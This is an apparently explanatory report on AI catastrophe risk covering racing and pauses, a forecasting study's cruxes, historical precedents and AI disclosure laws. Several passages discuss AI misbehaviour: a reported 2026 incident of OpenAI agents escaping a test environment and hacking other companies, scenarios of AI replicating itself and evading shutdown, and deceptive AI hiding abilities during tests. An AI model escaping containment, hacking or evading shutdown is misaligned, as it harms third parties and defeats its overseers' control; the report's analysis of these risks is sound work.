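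In a prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by racing, whatever the other does. Suppose a company values racing alone at 4, slowing together at 3, racing together at 1 and slowing alone at 0. Racing gets it 4 rather than 3 if its rival slows, and 1 rather than 0 if its rival races, so even a sincere promise from the rival to slow down wouldn't change its decision.

But a company that believed a race could kill everyone might value racing alone at only 2. It would then prefer to slow down as long as its rival did. With these numbers, slowing is the better choice once the company is more than 50% confident that the rival will slow too. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Neither side wants a race, but they can still end up in one if they don't trust each other to slow down.

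What the tools in the employees' letter could achieve depends on which game the companies are in. Reliable monitoring might be enough in an assurance game, because each company only needs to know that the others have slowed, but in a prisoner's dilemma somebody also has to punish those who cheat. The company leaders talk as if they were in an assurance game, but investors who want the largest share of the market may put them in a prisoner's dilemma.

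A lot could depend on whether competitors can agree to slow down. In the model from *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the chance of catastrophe is 80% if the two competitors race and 6.7% if both keep to a 24-month pause. One expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks that getting companies and countries to slow down could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear arms treaties. Time is also short, and Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

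Companies can stop on their own for a short time. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause model training. But a pause to investigate an accident is much easier to justify to investors than a year-long pause before one happens, which is closer to what the letter's signatories want to make possible.

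### Whether the warnings are marketing

Critics point out that the people issuing these warnings run companies that keep building the technology. Ball argues in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity. Karpf (2026) asks in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* why the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic is winning the race and was preparing to sell shares to the public while boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. Fudan University notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed for the share sale days before its June report. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) asks whether the September proposal was a safety pause or a strategic retreat.

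People who call the warnings marketing can mean that companies exaggerate the danger to make their products look powerful, or that companies sincerely fear the danger but propose rules that would protect their own lead. Karpf is more concerned with the second and accepts that Amodei's worry may be genuine. Evidence that companies are sincere rebuts only the first accusation.

Ball's version does not easily explain warnings from people who gain nothing from AI sales. Yudkowsky was warning about superintelligence long before there was a sizable AI industry, and he wants to shut down much of the business that the warnings supposedly promote. Amodei worked on AI risks in 2016, well before Anthropic existed. If executives were exaggerating, they would also be expected to sound more alarmed in public than in private. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, described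 the reverse in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, also complains that Amodei softened his language about AI takeover. But softer language could also have a commercial motive, since customers and investors may not want to hear that a product could kill them.

A company's motives affect how far to trust its word, but they don't determine the size of the risk. A firm that sells burglar alarms profits from warnings about burglars, but those warnings may still be true. It makes sense to give less weight to the companies' statements and more to those of people with less at stake, such as academics without ties to them.

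The companies mainly reply that if they didn't build AI, others would. Amodei argues in his September essay that not building it would deprive people of its benefits or place the technology "in the hands of authoritarian powers". He also hopes that a successful and careful company will make its rivals compete on safety.

This is a reasonable argument if somebody else would build the same systems almost as soon and with less care. But the least careful company can make it too, and each new competitor puts more pressure on the rest. It is also a better argument for staying in the race than for racing at full speed. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the leader can pause alone for as long as 12 months before the follower overtakes it. Scher and colleagues' estimate for the United States is shorter, at six months, but even that would allow a company with a similar lead to stop for a while without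 losing it.

### What would tell the explanations apart

A company's decision to keep building is weak evidence for either explanation, because we would expect it under both. After Amodei called for a slowdown, METR reported faster progress at Anthropic. A cynic would expect that, but so would someone who believed Amodei and thought it useless for one company to slow down alone.

Actions against a company's own interest are more informative. Willison (2026) quotes a test from the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, in which the laboratory with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else could have access to it. Howard, who doesn't want a slowdown, says Anthropic does the opposite. The test is a little harsh on a company acting alone, since a rival could use the model to take the lead and then ignore the rule. A fairer test would be whether a company supports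 the rule for whoever is ahead, including itself.

Amodei's rivals have also weakened his excuse for not slowing down. Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to his September proposal, according to Karpf. If the companies now accept limits that outsiders can verify and that restrict the leader at least as much as its competitors, the charge of marketing will be hard to sustain. If they praise the idea but lobby against every enforceable version, the charge will look much stronger. Internal documents would also help to assess it, especially risk estimates that executives wrote for colleagues and didn't expect anyone else to read.

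The claim about leaving the work to others needs different evidence, because it could be false even if everyone who makes it is sincere. Researchers could record how long competitors took to match models that leading companies held back, and what safeguards those competitors used. If a less careful rival caught up within weeks, abstaining would have achieved little. If catching up took a year, the leading company could have spent much of that time on safety without losing its lead.

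## What concerned and sceptical forecasters disagree about

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk and asked them what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues published the results in 2024. The eleven people in the concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI. Recruitment for this group began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the earlier persuasion tournament. We can infer little about opinion in general from the size of the gap, because the researchers chose people who disagreed, but the participants had to explain their disagreement in unusual detail.

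The two groups argued in an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they had to summarise each other's views. The sceptics also read the standard arguments for worrying about AI and questioned outside experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, while the median concerned participant spent 31.

The groups barely converged. The sceptics' median forecast of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The concerned group had eleven members, so its median was the sixth-highest forecast. The same participant held that place at the beginning and the end, so the drop is one person's change of mind. That participant explained that the reaction to AI risk over the previous months had been more serious than they expected.

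### Measuring a crux

In this study, a crux is a question whose answer would change someone's forecast of catastrophe. The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, and the researchers turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all of which would resolve by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four. For each question, they estimated the probability that the answer would be yes and what their forecast of catastrophe would be if it was. The researchers then calculated the forecast for a no, because the two conditional forecasts, weighted by the probability of each answer, must average to the overall forecast.

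A good crux would change the forecast a lot, and has a reasonable chance of doing so. Rosenberg and colleagues combine these in a measure called the value of information:

Value = P(yes) × D(forecast if yes) + P(no) × D(forecast if no)

D is the distance between the current forecast, *p*, and the new one, *q*, with logarithms to base 10:

D(*q*) = *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

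Suppose a forecaster gives catastrophe a 20% chance and thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will try to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If they would raise their catastrophe forecast to 28% if AI did this, their forecast if it didn't must be 15.7%. The value of the question is 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267, or about 0.0045. A crystal ball that revealed whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.217, so the question is about 2% as informative, which is typical of the concerned group's better cruxes.

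A second measure estimates how much less two people would disagree once they knew the answer to a question. By this measure, the best crux was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside a controlled environment.

The median pair for this question was a sceptic, alias Blake, at 0.2% and a concerned participant, alias Yael, at 22.9%. A yes would raise Yael's forecast to 30.5% and a no would lower it to 19.4%, while Blake's would hardly move. The researchers combined the pair's views into a 22% chance of a yes. The expected gap afterwards is therefore about 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or 21.6 percentage points, compared with 22.7 before. So the best crux in the study would be expected to narrow the gap by about one point, mostly because METR would probably not find these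 abilities and Yael's forecast would fall slightly. If METR did find them, the gap would widen to about 30.3 points.

### The leading cruxes and where they stand

The first four questions in the table were the most informative for the concerned group, and the other five for the sceptics. Each figure is a separate median, so the forecasts in a row don't average out exactly.

| Question, resolving by 2030 | Chance of yes: concerned / sceptics | Concerned forecast of catastrophe: if yes / if no | Sceptics' forecast of catastrophe: if yes / if no |
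|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own risk forecasts | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 18.9% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| METR or a similar body finds that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to the alignment problem | 5% / 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
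| The tournament's median superforecaster gives extinction from AI at least 5% | 30% / 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Top superforecasters think technology capable of causing extinction is at least 90% likely by 2100 | 40% / 20% | 25% / 25% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
| An AI intentionally sways a democratic election on its own | 2% / 0.3% | 20% / 20.9% | 1% / 0.1% |
| A developer tries to disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 30% / 5% | 30% / 17.8% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
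| An international AI safety body includes the US and China | 25% / 15% | 17% / 22.2% | 0.1% / 0.12% |

For each group, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median sceptic gave no weight to alignment researchers' views, and one sceptic wrote that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me". The answer to the question about alignment researchers would probably widen the gap between the groups, because the researchers will most likely stay worried and the concerned group would then become more worried.

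As of December 2026, most of these questions are still open. The two about superforecasters depend on what forecasters say in 2030. None of the major powers has declared war on another. This year's calls from Anthropic and from AI companies' employees for the option to slow down suggest that neither an agreed solution to alignment nor the international body is close. The election question would require proof that an AI acted on its own and on purpose.

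The question about disabling an AI system is probably the closest to resolving yes. It counts hacking that nobody told the AI to do as power-seeking behaviour. OpenAI's agents hacked other companies in July 2026, and a judge would have to decide whether the pause in training that followed counts as trying to disable the system. The incident is also relevant to the METR question but can't settle it, because an evaluator would have to find all three abilities, including successful resistance to shutdown.

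One weaker crux, whether AI would solve a problem such as one of the unsolved Millennium Prize problems, has almost certainly resolved. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The sceptics had given such a result a 20% chance, and the concerned group had given it 10%. The sceptics had also said that it would barely affect their forecast of catastrophe, which would be 0.12% if AI solved such a problem and 0.10% if it did not, so impressive AI progress alone was unlikely to bring the two groups together.

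With so few people, the ranking of the questions is partly luck. When the researchers resampled the participants at random, the concerned group's top questions mostly kept their ranks, but the order of most of the sceptics' questions was noise. The quick answers could also be unreliable. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said that two escalating AI disasters would raise their forecast to 37%. After an hour's thought about nearly the same question, the median was 17%, which was lower than the forecast if the disasters didn't happen.

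### Misunderstanding and different time horizons

Misunderstanding explains little of the gap between the two groups. In a survey after the project, each group summarised the other's best arguments much as that group did itself. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's forum post about the study noticed one important exception. The concerned group's list began with the argument that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive, but the sceptics' summary of the concerned case left it out. The sceptics understood the individual dangers but may not have fully grasped that the concerned group saw disaster as the default outcome.

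Different expectations for the years to 2030 don't explain much of the disagreement either. No single question accounted for more than a small part of it, although the researchers didn't ask about the combined effect of several surprising answers. A very low forecast also limits how much someone can expect to change their mind. If someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance thought they were more than 10% likely to later raise that forecast above 1%, their forecast should already be higher than 0.1%.

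The groups' forecasts were much closer when the researchers asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of harms. These included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and very low well-being, meaning that people in the median country rate their lives below 4 out of 10. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause at least one of these by 3023, and the sceptics gave 30%. But they disagreed about the timing. The concerned group gave a 35% chance of such harm before 2100 and only 4% after, while the sceptics gave 7.6% before 2100, 12% in the following century and 20% after that.

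The groups disagree about which outcomes are likely as well as when they might happen. Counting a wider range of harms had already brought their forecasts for 2100 much closer, to within a factor of five, compared with a factor of 167 for existential catastrophe alone. Most of the sceptics' 7.6% came from outcomes in which people survive but live badly. The concerned group put the chance of AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 at 32%, compared with 1% for the sceptics.

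The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Yet both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% and 90%. The sceptics expected the remaining few per cent to take a very long time, as the last difficulties with self-driving cars have. They also thought robots would lag behind software, and that companies might not deploy powerful AI widely even once they had it.

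### Base rates and the burden of proof

Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics wanted strong evidence that AI would end humanity within 77 years, because humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group thought it would be extraordinary for people to live safely alongside something much more intelligent than themselves.

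These starting points lead to different estimates. If extinction requires four things to go wrong, each with a 20% chance given the ones before, the risk is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. If survival requires four things to go right, each with a 90% chance given the ones before, the risk is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. These numbers are invented, but the gap between the two results is roughly the gap between the groups, and neither calculation contains an arithmetic error. The first estimate is too low if there are other routes to extinction, and the second is too high if humanity could survive one of the failures.

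Base rates can't easily settle which calculation is better, because they depend on what AI is compared with. Blake cited earlier scares that came to nothing, such as the population bomb and the Y2K bug. The concerned group pointed to the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. The group took base rates seriously enough that one member cut their forecast from 22.9% to 17.5% after finding that the record of *Homo sapiens* wiping out other human species was less bleak than they had thought.

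During a call, a concerned participant with the alias Wesley told Blake that AI progress was like a car that keeps accelerating while its driver can only steer. Blake accepted that the car might crash, but said that forecasting extinction by 2100 was like predicting a crash between two particular markers on the highway. Blake also thought that detailed stories of doom deserve little weight because events rarely match anyone's theory. Wesley later asked why humans should survive in nearly all the outcomes that nobody had predicted.

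Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's post had a similar argument about the burden of proof. One suggested that the concerned group relied on long theoretical arguments because they had to explain why the future would break with precedent, while sceptics only had to say that nothing like this had ever happened. Another replied that this might explain the long arguments but didn't make them more reliable. This reader added that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one had failed to persuade people chosen for their good forecasting records.

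That is a strong point against anyone who is very confident of disaster. But precedent alone can't support a forecast as low as 0.12%, because the sceptics also gave a 90% chance to something unprecedented, AI that outperforms people at nearly all economically relevant thinking. History is a much weaker guide to what would happen after that.

The sceptics believed that society changes slowly. Slow adoption of AI would give governments more time to respond, but governments would also be slow to change. The sceptics' view depended on institutions adapting faster than the danger grew, and the concerned group doubted that they would.

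### Institutions or technology

Rosenberg and colleagues identify four main sources of the long-run disagreement: how soon AI will far surpass people at everything relevant, how likely it is to develop goals that lead to extinction, how hard it will remain to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. Only the last is mainly about institutions. They did not measure how much each source contributed, so their study can't show how much of the disagreement comes from beliefs about institutions and how much from beliefs about the technology.

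The concerned group seem to have expected some government action. In quick forecasts, they gave an 80% chance that by 2030 the US government would require AI systems to be tested before release, while the sceptics gave 10%. This was among the widest disagreements in the study, yet the median member of each group said that knowing the answer wouldn't change their forecast of catastrophe at all.

Participants spent longer on whether the US would adopt at least five of twelve AI policies suggested by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy. This time the sceptics were more hopeful, giving adoption a 50% chance against the concerned group's 36%. The concerned group's forecast of catastrophe would be 18% with adoption and 27.8% without it, while the sceptics' would be 0.10% and 0.14%. The gap between the groups is more than a hundredfold either way, so different expectations about whether the US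 will adopt these policies explain almost none of it. The groups could still disagree about whether the whole response, including what companies and other countries do, would succeed by 2100.

Some concerned participants had apparently given little thought to how the public and policymakers would respond to AI risk. Three of the six who lowered their forecasts cited growing attention from these groups or the prospect of regulation. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because coordination and a slowdown now looked more likely. Another went from 21% to 18% and said that regulation hadn't really been part of their original model. These changes are hard to reconcile with the group's expectation that particular policies would make little difference, and they suggest that people are poor at predicting what will change their minds.

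Several sceptics trusted people to respond. One compared humanity to an immune system that reacts when AI does something bad, and some said that the concerned group underestimated our instinct for self-preservation. But Blake told Wesley that current safeguards didn't look sufficient and that better ones might not arrive in time. Wesley couldn't see how that was consistent with Blake's forecast of about one in a thousand. The two are consistent if Blake also thought that AI was unlikely to want to kill everyone and would find it very difficult to do so.

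The sceptics didn't especially trust people to use AI well, either. They gave a 4% chance that human misuse, such as a global surveillance state, would make life miserable by 2100, twice the concerned group's figure. The median forecasts for AI intentionally causing extinction were 0.02% among the sceptics and 12% among the concerned group. If faith in institutions were the main difference, one would expect the sceptics to be less worried about misuse too. My reading would be different if the researchers had asked directly for the chance that the response fails, which a future study could easily do.

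### Surveys of other experts

Severin Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), links the disagreement to differences in knowledge. Many of the AI experts surveyed had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety, and those who knew least about them were also the least concerned about catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) summarises the results as a split between experts who saw AI as a controllable tool and those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent.

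The two camps resemble the groups in the 2023 study, where some sceptics expected AI to remain a tool. Those sceptics spent weeks studying the arguments and still gave very low forecasts, so ignorance can't fully explain the disagreement. Ignorance may explain more of the disagreement among AI researchers at large, most of whom have never done anything similar. As with the larger survey of AI researchers, the correlation also doesn't show whether the knowledge or the worry came first.

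Neither study can show how common each source of disagreement is among experts. Rosenberg and colleagues studied eleven people on each side, chosen partly for their ability to explain their views, and left out anyone whose forecast fell between the two camps. Even within a camp, people disagreed about which events would be reassuring. If METR showed that AI could replicate itself and evade shutdown, most of the concerned group would become more worried, but one member would lower their forecast from 60% to 3%. That member reasoned that a dangerous system clever enough to pass the test would probably hide its abilities, so one that demonstrated them was more likely to be safe.

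## How institutions responded to earlier warnings

The sceptics and the concerned forecasters can both find support in history for what they expect of institutions. Governments agreed to protect the ozone layer, programmers fixed the Y2K computer fault, and nobody has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. But nuclear forces have nearly used them by mistake, and most governments were badly prepared for COVID-19.

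### The ozone layer

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet radiation. According to IGSD's *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025), the warning came with a call for a boycott. The danger remained largely theoretical until 1985, when scientists discovered a huge hole in the ozone over Antarctica. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* describes the fear that followed. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, only two years after the discovery but 13 years after the warning.

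A substitute also made agreement easier. DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. Third Bit's *Lessons from Ozone* (2026) says that the company argued for years that alternatives were technically impossible, then announced workable ones shortly after the signing. The technical obstacle can't have been that great, since Dialogue Earth reports that DuPont identified the leading substitute in 1976 and patented a process for making it in 1980. Presumably few customers would have paid for a new chemical while the old one was legal. By the time of the negotiations, the larger producers saw that they could profit from regulation, and DuPont backed the first draft of the treaty, according to the Rapid Transition Alliance.

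The original treaty required countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs, but governments tightened it several times. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that did not join. Grey and Segerie add that financial help and technology transfer made joining attractive to developing countries.

The ozone layer is now recovering. Schaefer's *The Montreal Protocol* cites a US Environmental Protection Agency estimate that without the treaty, the ozone layer would have collapsed by 2050, causing another 280 million cases of skin cancer in the United States alone. But the main substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and EIA's *Four before Forty* (2025) criticizes governments for doing little about nitrous oxide, which also depletes ozone.

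How much of this applies to AI remains in dispute. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal for halting unchecked development of advanced AI, cites the phase-out of CFCs as a precedent. But refrigerators work with other coolants, whereas a government that expects superintelligence to bring enormous wealth or military power won't regard a weaker AI system as an equivalent.

### The Y2K fault

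To save memory, early programmers stored years as two digits, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. IBM dates the first concerns to the early 1990s and widespread warnings to the end of the decade. Organisations worldwide then spent more than $100 billion finding and fixing faults, according to Scientific American. In November 1999, a Federal Reserve governor said that inspectors had visited every American bank and rated over 99% satisfactory (Michigan Public, 2024). When the date came, there were only minor problems.

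IT Brew's *Why nothing happened during Y2K* (2025) credits the clear deadline for the lack of disruption. Engineers could also test a repair by setting a computer's clock forward. I think incentives mattered at least as much as either, because a bank could mostly protect itself by fixing its own systems and didn't have to wait for its rivals to promise to fix theirs.

 

Relief over Y2K quickly turned to derision, and people called the whole effort a hoax, according to TIME. Newsday reports that John Koskinen, who led the US government's preparations, testified that he knew of nobody working on the problem who doubted they had avoided a major risk. The people who did the repairs had an interest in saying so, and eWeek's *Some Perspective 5 Years After Y2K* dismisses such claims as rationalisation after the fact.

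The best evidence of Y2K sceptics is that South Korea, Russia and many small businesses did little to prepare and still had few problems. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* replies that software makers distributed their repairs worldwide, which protected people who hadn't prepared. This explanation fits standard commercial software better than programs that organisations had written for themselves. An engineer quoted in CIO Australia's *Was the Y2K Millennium Bug fear overblown?* points out that many chips inside machines don't track the date, so some of the fear was misplaced. The danger was probably real for business software and exaggerated for much else.

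When a response succeeds, nobody sees the disaster it prevented, so the warning looks exaggerated. In an invented example, someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the Y2K fault is serious, and that if it is, repairs have a 90% chance of preventing visible trouble. A quiet New Year is then 90% likely if the fault was serious and certain if it wasn't. By Bayes' rule, their estimate that it was serious should fall only to 47%. If they forgot about the repairs, they might think a quiet New Year was only 10% likely with a serious fault, and would cut their estimate to 9%.

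The quiet outcome doesn't support the warning either, since it should still slightly lower the estimate of the risk. Better evidence comes from before the deadline, such as the faults engineers found when they reviewed and tested code. AI companies could keep similar records of what their safeguards stop.

### Nuclear weapons

Physicists warned about nuclear weapons before anyone had built one. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from this history. Soon after the discovery of fission in 1938, Leó Szilárd tried to persuade other physicists to keep their research secret, with limited success. In 1946 the United States presented the United Nations with the Baruch Plan, under which an international organisation would have controlled the raw materials and held a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities.

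The plan failed, partly because the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed only in 1968, after the superpowers had become vulnerable to each other's nuclear weapons and both wanted to stop other countries from acquiring them. The plan's failure suggests that if the leading country in AI proposes a halt, its rivals may see the proposal as a way of staying ahead.

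Verification made later agreements possible. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts over a dozen nuclear agreements that required it. The treaty banning biological weapons has no formal verification, and *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) reports that this allowed violations. Countries rejected a proposed verification system partly because they feared it would expose commercial secrets, an objection that AI companies could also raise.

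The nuclear war that many people feared in the 1940s hasn't happened, as *Just Like Yesterday* (2023) notes, but restraints on nuclear weapons are weakening. SIPRI counts about 12,187 warheads in nine countries and expects the long decline in the total to reverse (*Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks*, 2026). New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. In November, the American, Chinese and Russian leaders reaffirmed that nobody should ever fight a nuclear war, but China avoided committing itself to three-way negotiations, according to an analyst quoted in *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin’s Summit* (Cole, 2026).

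People disagree most about how close the world came to nuclear war. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams et al., 2014) describes 13 incidents between 1962 and 2002 in which nuclear weapons were nearly used. During the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. Its captain, who hadn't received word that the charges were for practice, thought war might have begun and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. Another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In 1980, a faulty computer chip led the US national security adviser to believe that 2,200 Soviet missiles were on their way, and he was within a minute of telling the president. In 1983, a Soviet satellite system signalled that five American missiles were approaching. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would be much larger and reported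 the warning as a false alarm.

Lewis and colleagues conclude that the world was lucky, and that individuals often prevented disaster by disobeying protocol. In *“On the brink”—really?*, Tertrais (2017) examines 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents and finds that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge were careful. The B-59 incident can support both views. Arkhipov was aboard partly by luck, but he had a say because three senior officers had to agree before a launch, a stronger safeguard than the two-officer rule on the other submarines in the group.

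The absence of nuclear war is evidence against very high risks, but it doesn't distinguish well between moderate and tiny ones. If each of the 13 incidents had an independent 5% chance of ending in nuclear use, the chance of avoiding it every time would be 51%. With a 20% chance each time, it would be under 6%.

### Pandemic preparedness

The 2019 Global Health Security Index scored 195 countries on their ability to handle an outbreak. The average was 40.2 out of 100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What a Global Health Survey Found Months Before the Coronavirus Pandemic*. The United States scored highest, at 83.5, but went on to report more COVID-19 cases and deaths than any other country. *Explaining covid-19 performance* concludes that the index correctly showed the world was unprepared but didn't predict how individual countries would do, partly because it didn't account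 for politics and social conditions.

China reported a cluster of unusual pneumonia on 31 December 2019, and the World Health Organization declared an international emergency a month later. Many Western governments waited until March to impose strict measures. If infections double every three days, a two-week delay multiplies them by about 25, so by the time the harm is obvious, a government has lost much of its chance to prevent it.

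South Korea and Taiwan contained COVID-19 early, as Think Global Health notes. Both had suffered outbreaks of related viruses, SARS in Taiwan in 2003 and MERS in South Korea in 2015, which supports the optimists' view that institutions learn from warning events. But China had also experienced SARS, and police in Wuhan still reprimanded a doctor who warned his colleagues about the new virus.

The WHO estimates that the COVID-19 pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. Regulators began to authorise vaccines within a year of the virus's discovery, which optimists can cite as a success. Pessimists can reply that most countries acted late even after they had detected the danger. WHO members didn't adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025, and they left its rules on sharing samples of dangerous pathogens to be negotiated later.

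### How AI compares

| Case | Warning to action | Was harm visible early? | Was there a substitute? | Who had to act? | How fast did the danger grow? | Could people undo a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | 13 years | Only from 1985 | Yes | A few big producers, then most governments | Over decades | Mostly, over decades |
| Y2K | Several years | Yes, in tests | Yes, repaired software | Each organisation for itself | Fixed deadline | Usually |
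| Nuclear weapons | 22 years from the Baruch Plan to the 1968 treaty | Yes, in 1945 | No | Mainly two superpowers | Over years, but minutes in a crisis | Not after a large war |
| COVID-19 | Weeks to months | Yes, but small at first | No, though vaccines came later | Nearly every government | Over days | Societies recovered, but millions died |
| Advanced AI | Still under way | Partly | Weaker or narrower AI | A few companies and states, probably more later | Over months, possibly faster | Perhaps not after a loss of control |

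A few companies make most advanced AI, as a few companies made most CFCs, and a government can regulate a handful of producers more easily than millions of users. But the ozone negotiators had 13 years, and the CFC makers could sell the replacement to the same customers.

Engineers can look for faults in an AI system before it fails, as they did with Y2K. Many AI safeguards also protect the company that pays for them, since customers don't want an unreliable product. However, a deceptive AI system might behave better when it is being tested, which a program with a date fault didn't do. A company that slows down for everyone's safety also pays alone for a benefit that others share, whereas a bank that repaired its computers protected its own business.

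The rivalry over AI is most like the nuclear arms race. Each side fears falling behind, and inspectors might be able to count computer chips much as they counted missiles. But AI is useful throughout the economy, so a strict limit would cost countries far more than a limit on warheads did. Software is also easier to copy and hide than a missile.

Much of the disagreement over which precedent fits AI is about speed. If AI progress accelerates sharply, COVID-19 is the closest match, because governments would have to act while the harm still looked small. If AI spreads through society as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, governments would have closer to the amount of time they had to address ozone depletion. More than one precedent may also apply at once. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) argues that AI changes the speed and scale of existing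 dangers, including nuclear and biological ones.

### Why a clean record can mislead

People choose historical cases after learning how they ended. *MAGIC* also mentions leaded petrol as a technology that governments phased out. But public health experts warned about it in the 1920s, and the United States didn't end its sale for road vehicles until 1996, so the case can illustrate a seventy-year delay as well as a success.

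Selective memory can make a low success rate look high. Suppose institutions handle 30 out of 100 dangers well, and writers remember half of the successes but only a tenth of the failures. They remember 15 successes and 7 failures, an apparent success rate of 68%. Writers who mostly remember failures, or who forget predicted disasters that never came, such as famines, will underestimate the success rate. The four cases here are famous, so they can show what helps a response but not how often responses succeed.

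Survivorship causes a different problem, because nobody is left to record a disaster that killed everyone. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) illustrates it with a simple model in which a catastrophe has probability *P* and observers survive it with probability *Q*. Among those who exist afterwards, the share with a catastrophe in their past is:

*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

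If 1,000 inhabited planets each had a 50% chance of a catastrophe that only one in ten would survive, about 500 would escape it and 50 would survive it. Only 50 of the 550 remaining planets, or 9%, would have a catastrophe in their history, so their inhabitants could easily think the risk was much lower than 50%.

The size of the bias depends on how deadly the event is. Most nuclear wars would probably leave survivors to record them, so eight decades without one are still evidence. The sceptics' argument that humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years is more affected, because if humanity had died out, no one would be here to observe it.

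*How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* uses when the Earth formed to estimate how often natural disasters destroy whole planets. If they were frequent, most observers would live on planets that had formed early, before a disaster had time to strike. The Earth formed fairly late, which suggests that such disasters are rare. However, the Earth's age can't be used to estimate the danger from a technology that people have only just invented.

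## What governments and companies have done about AI risk

Governments and companies have only a short record of acting on AI risk. Three American states and the European Union have passed laws on the most advanced models, the US government has restricted access to two of these models, and the leading companies have let in outside evaluators. Congress has passed no law on catastrophic AI risk. Most measures so far help people detect a danger, and far fewer would help them stop a dangerous model.

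### Laws that make companies disclose

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to report incidents and publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and it bars them from punishing employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), New York will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks. They will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, but the audits don't start until 2028.

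The EU AI Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce any large-scale risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's separate rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The delay would have very little effect on the risk of catastrophe, which mostly falls under the rules for general-purpose models.

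| Law | What it requires | Who enforces it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Published framework, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection | State attorney general | Independent audits, power to block a model |
| New York RAISE Act | Published framework, incident reports within 72 hours | State attorney general, with an office in the financial regulator | Independent audits, power to block a model |
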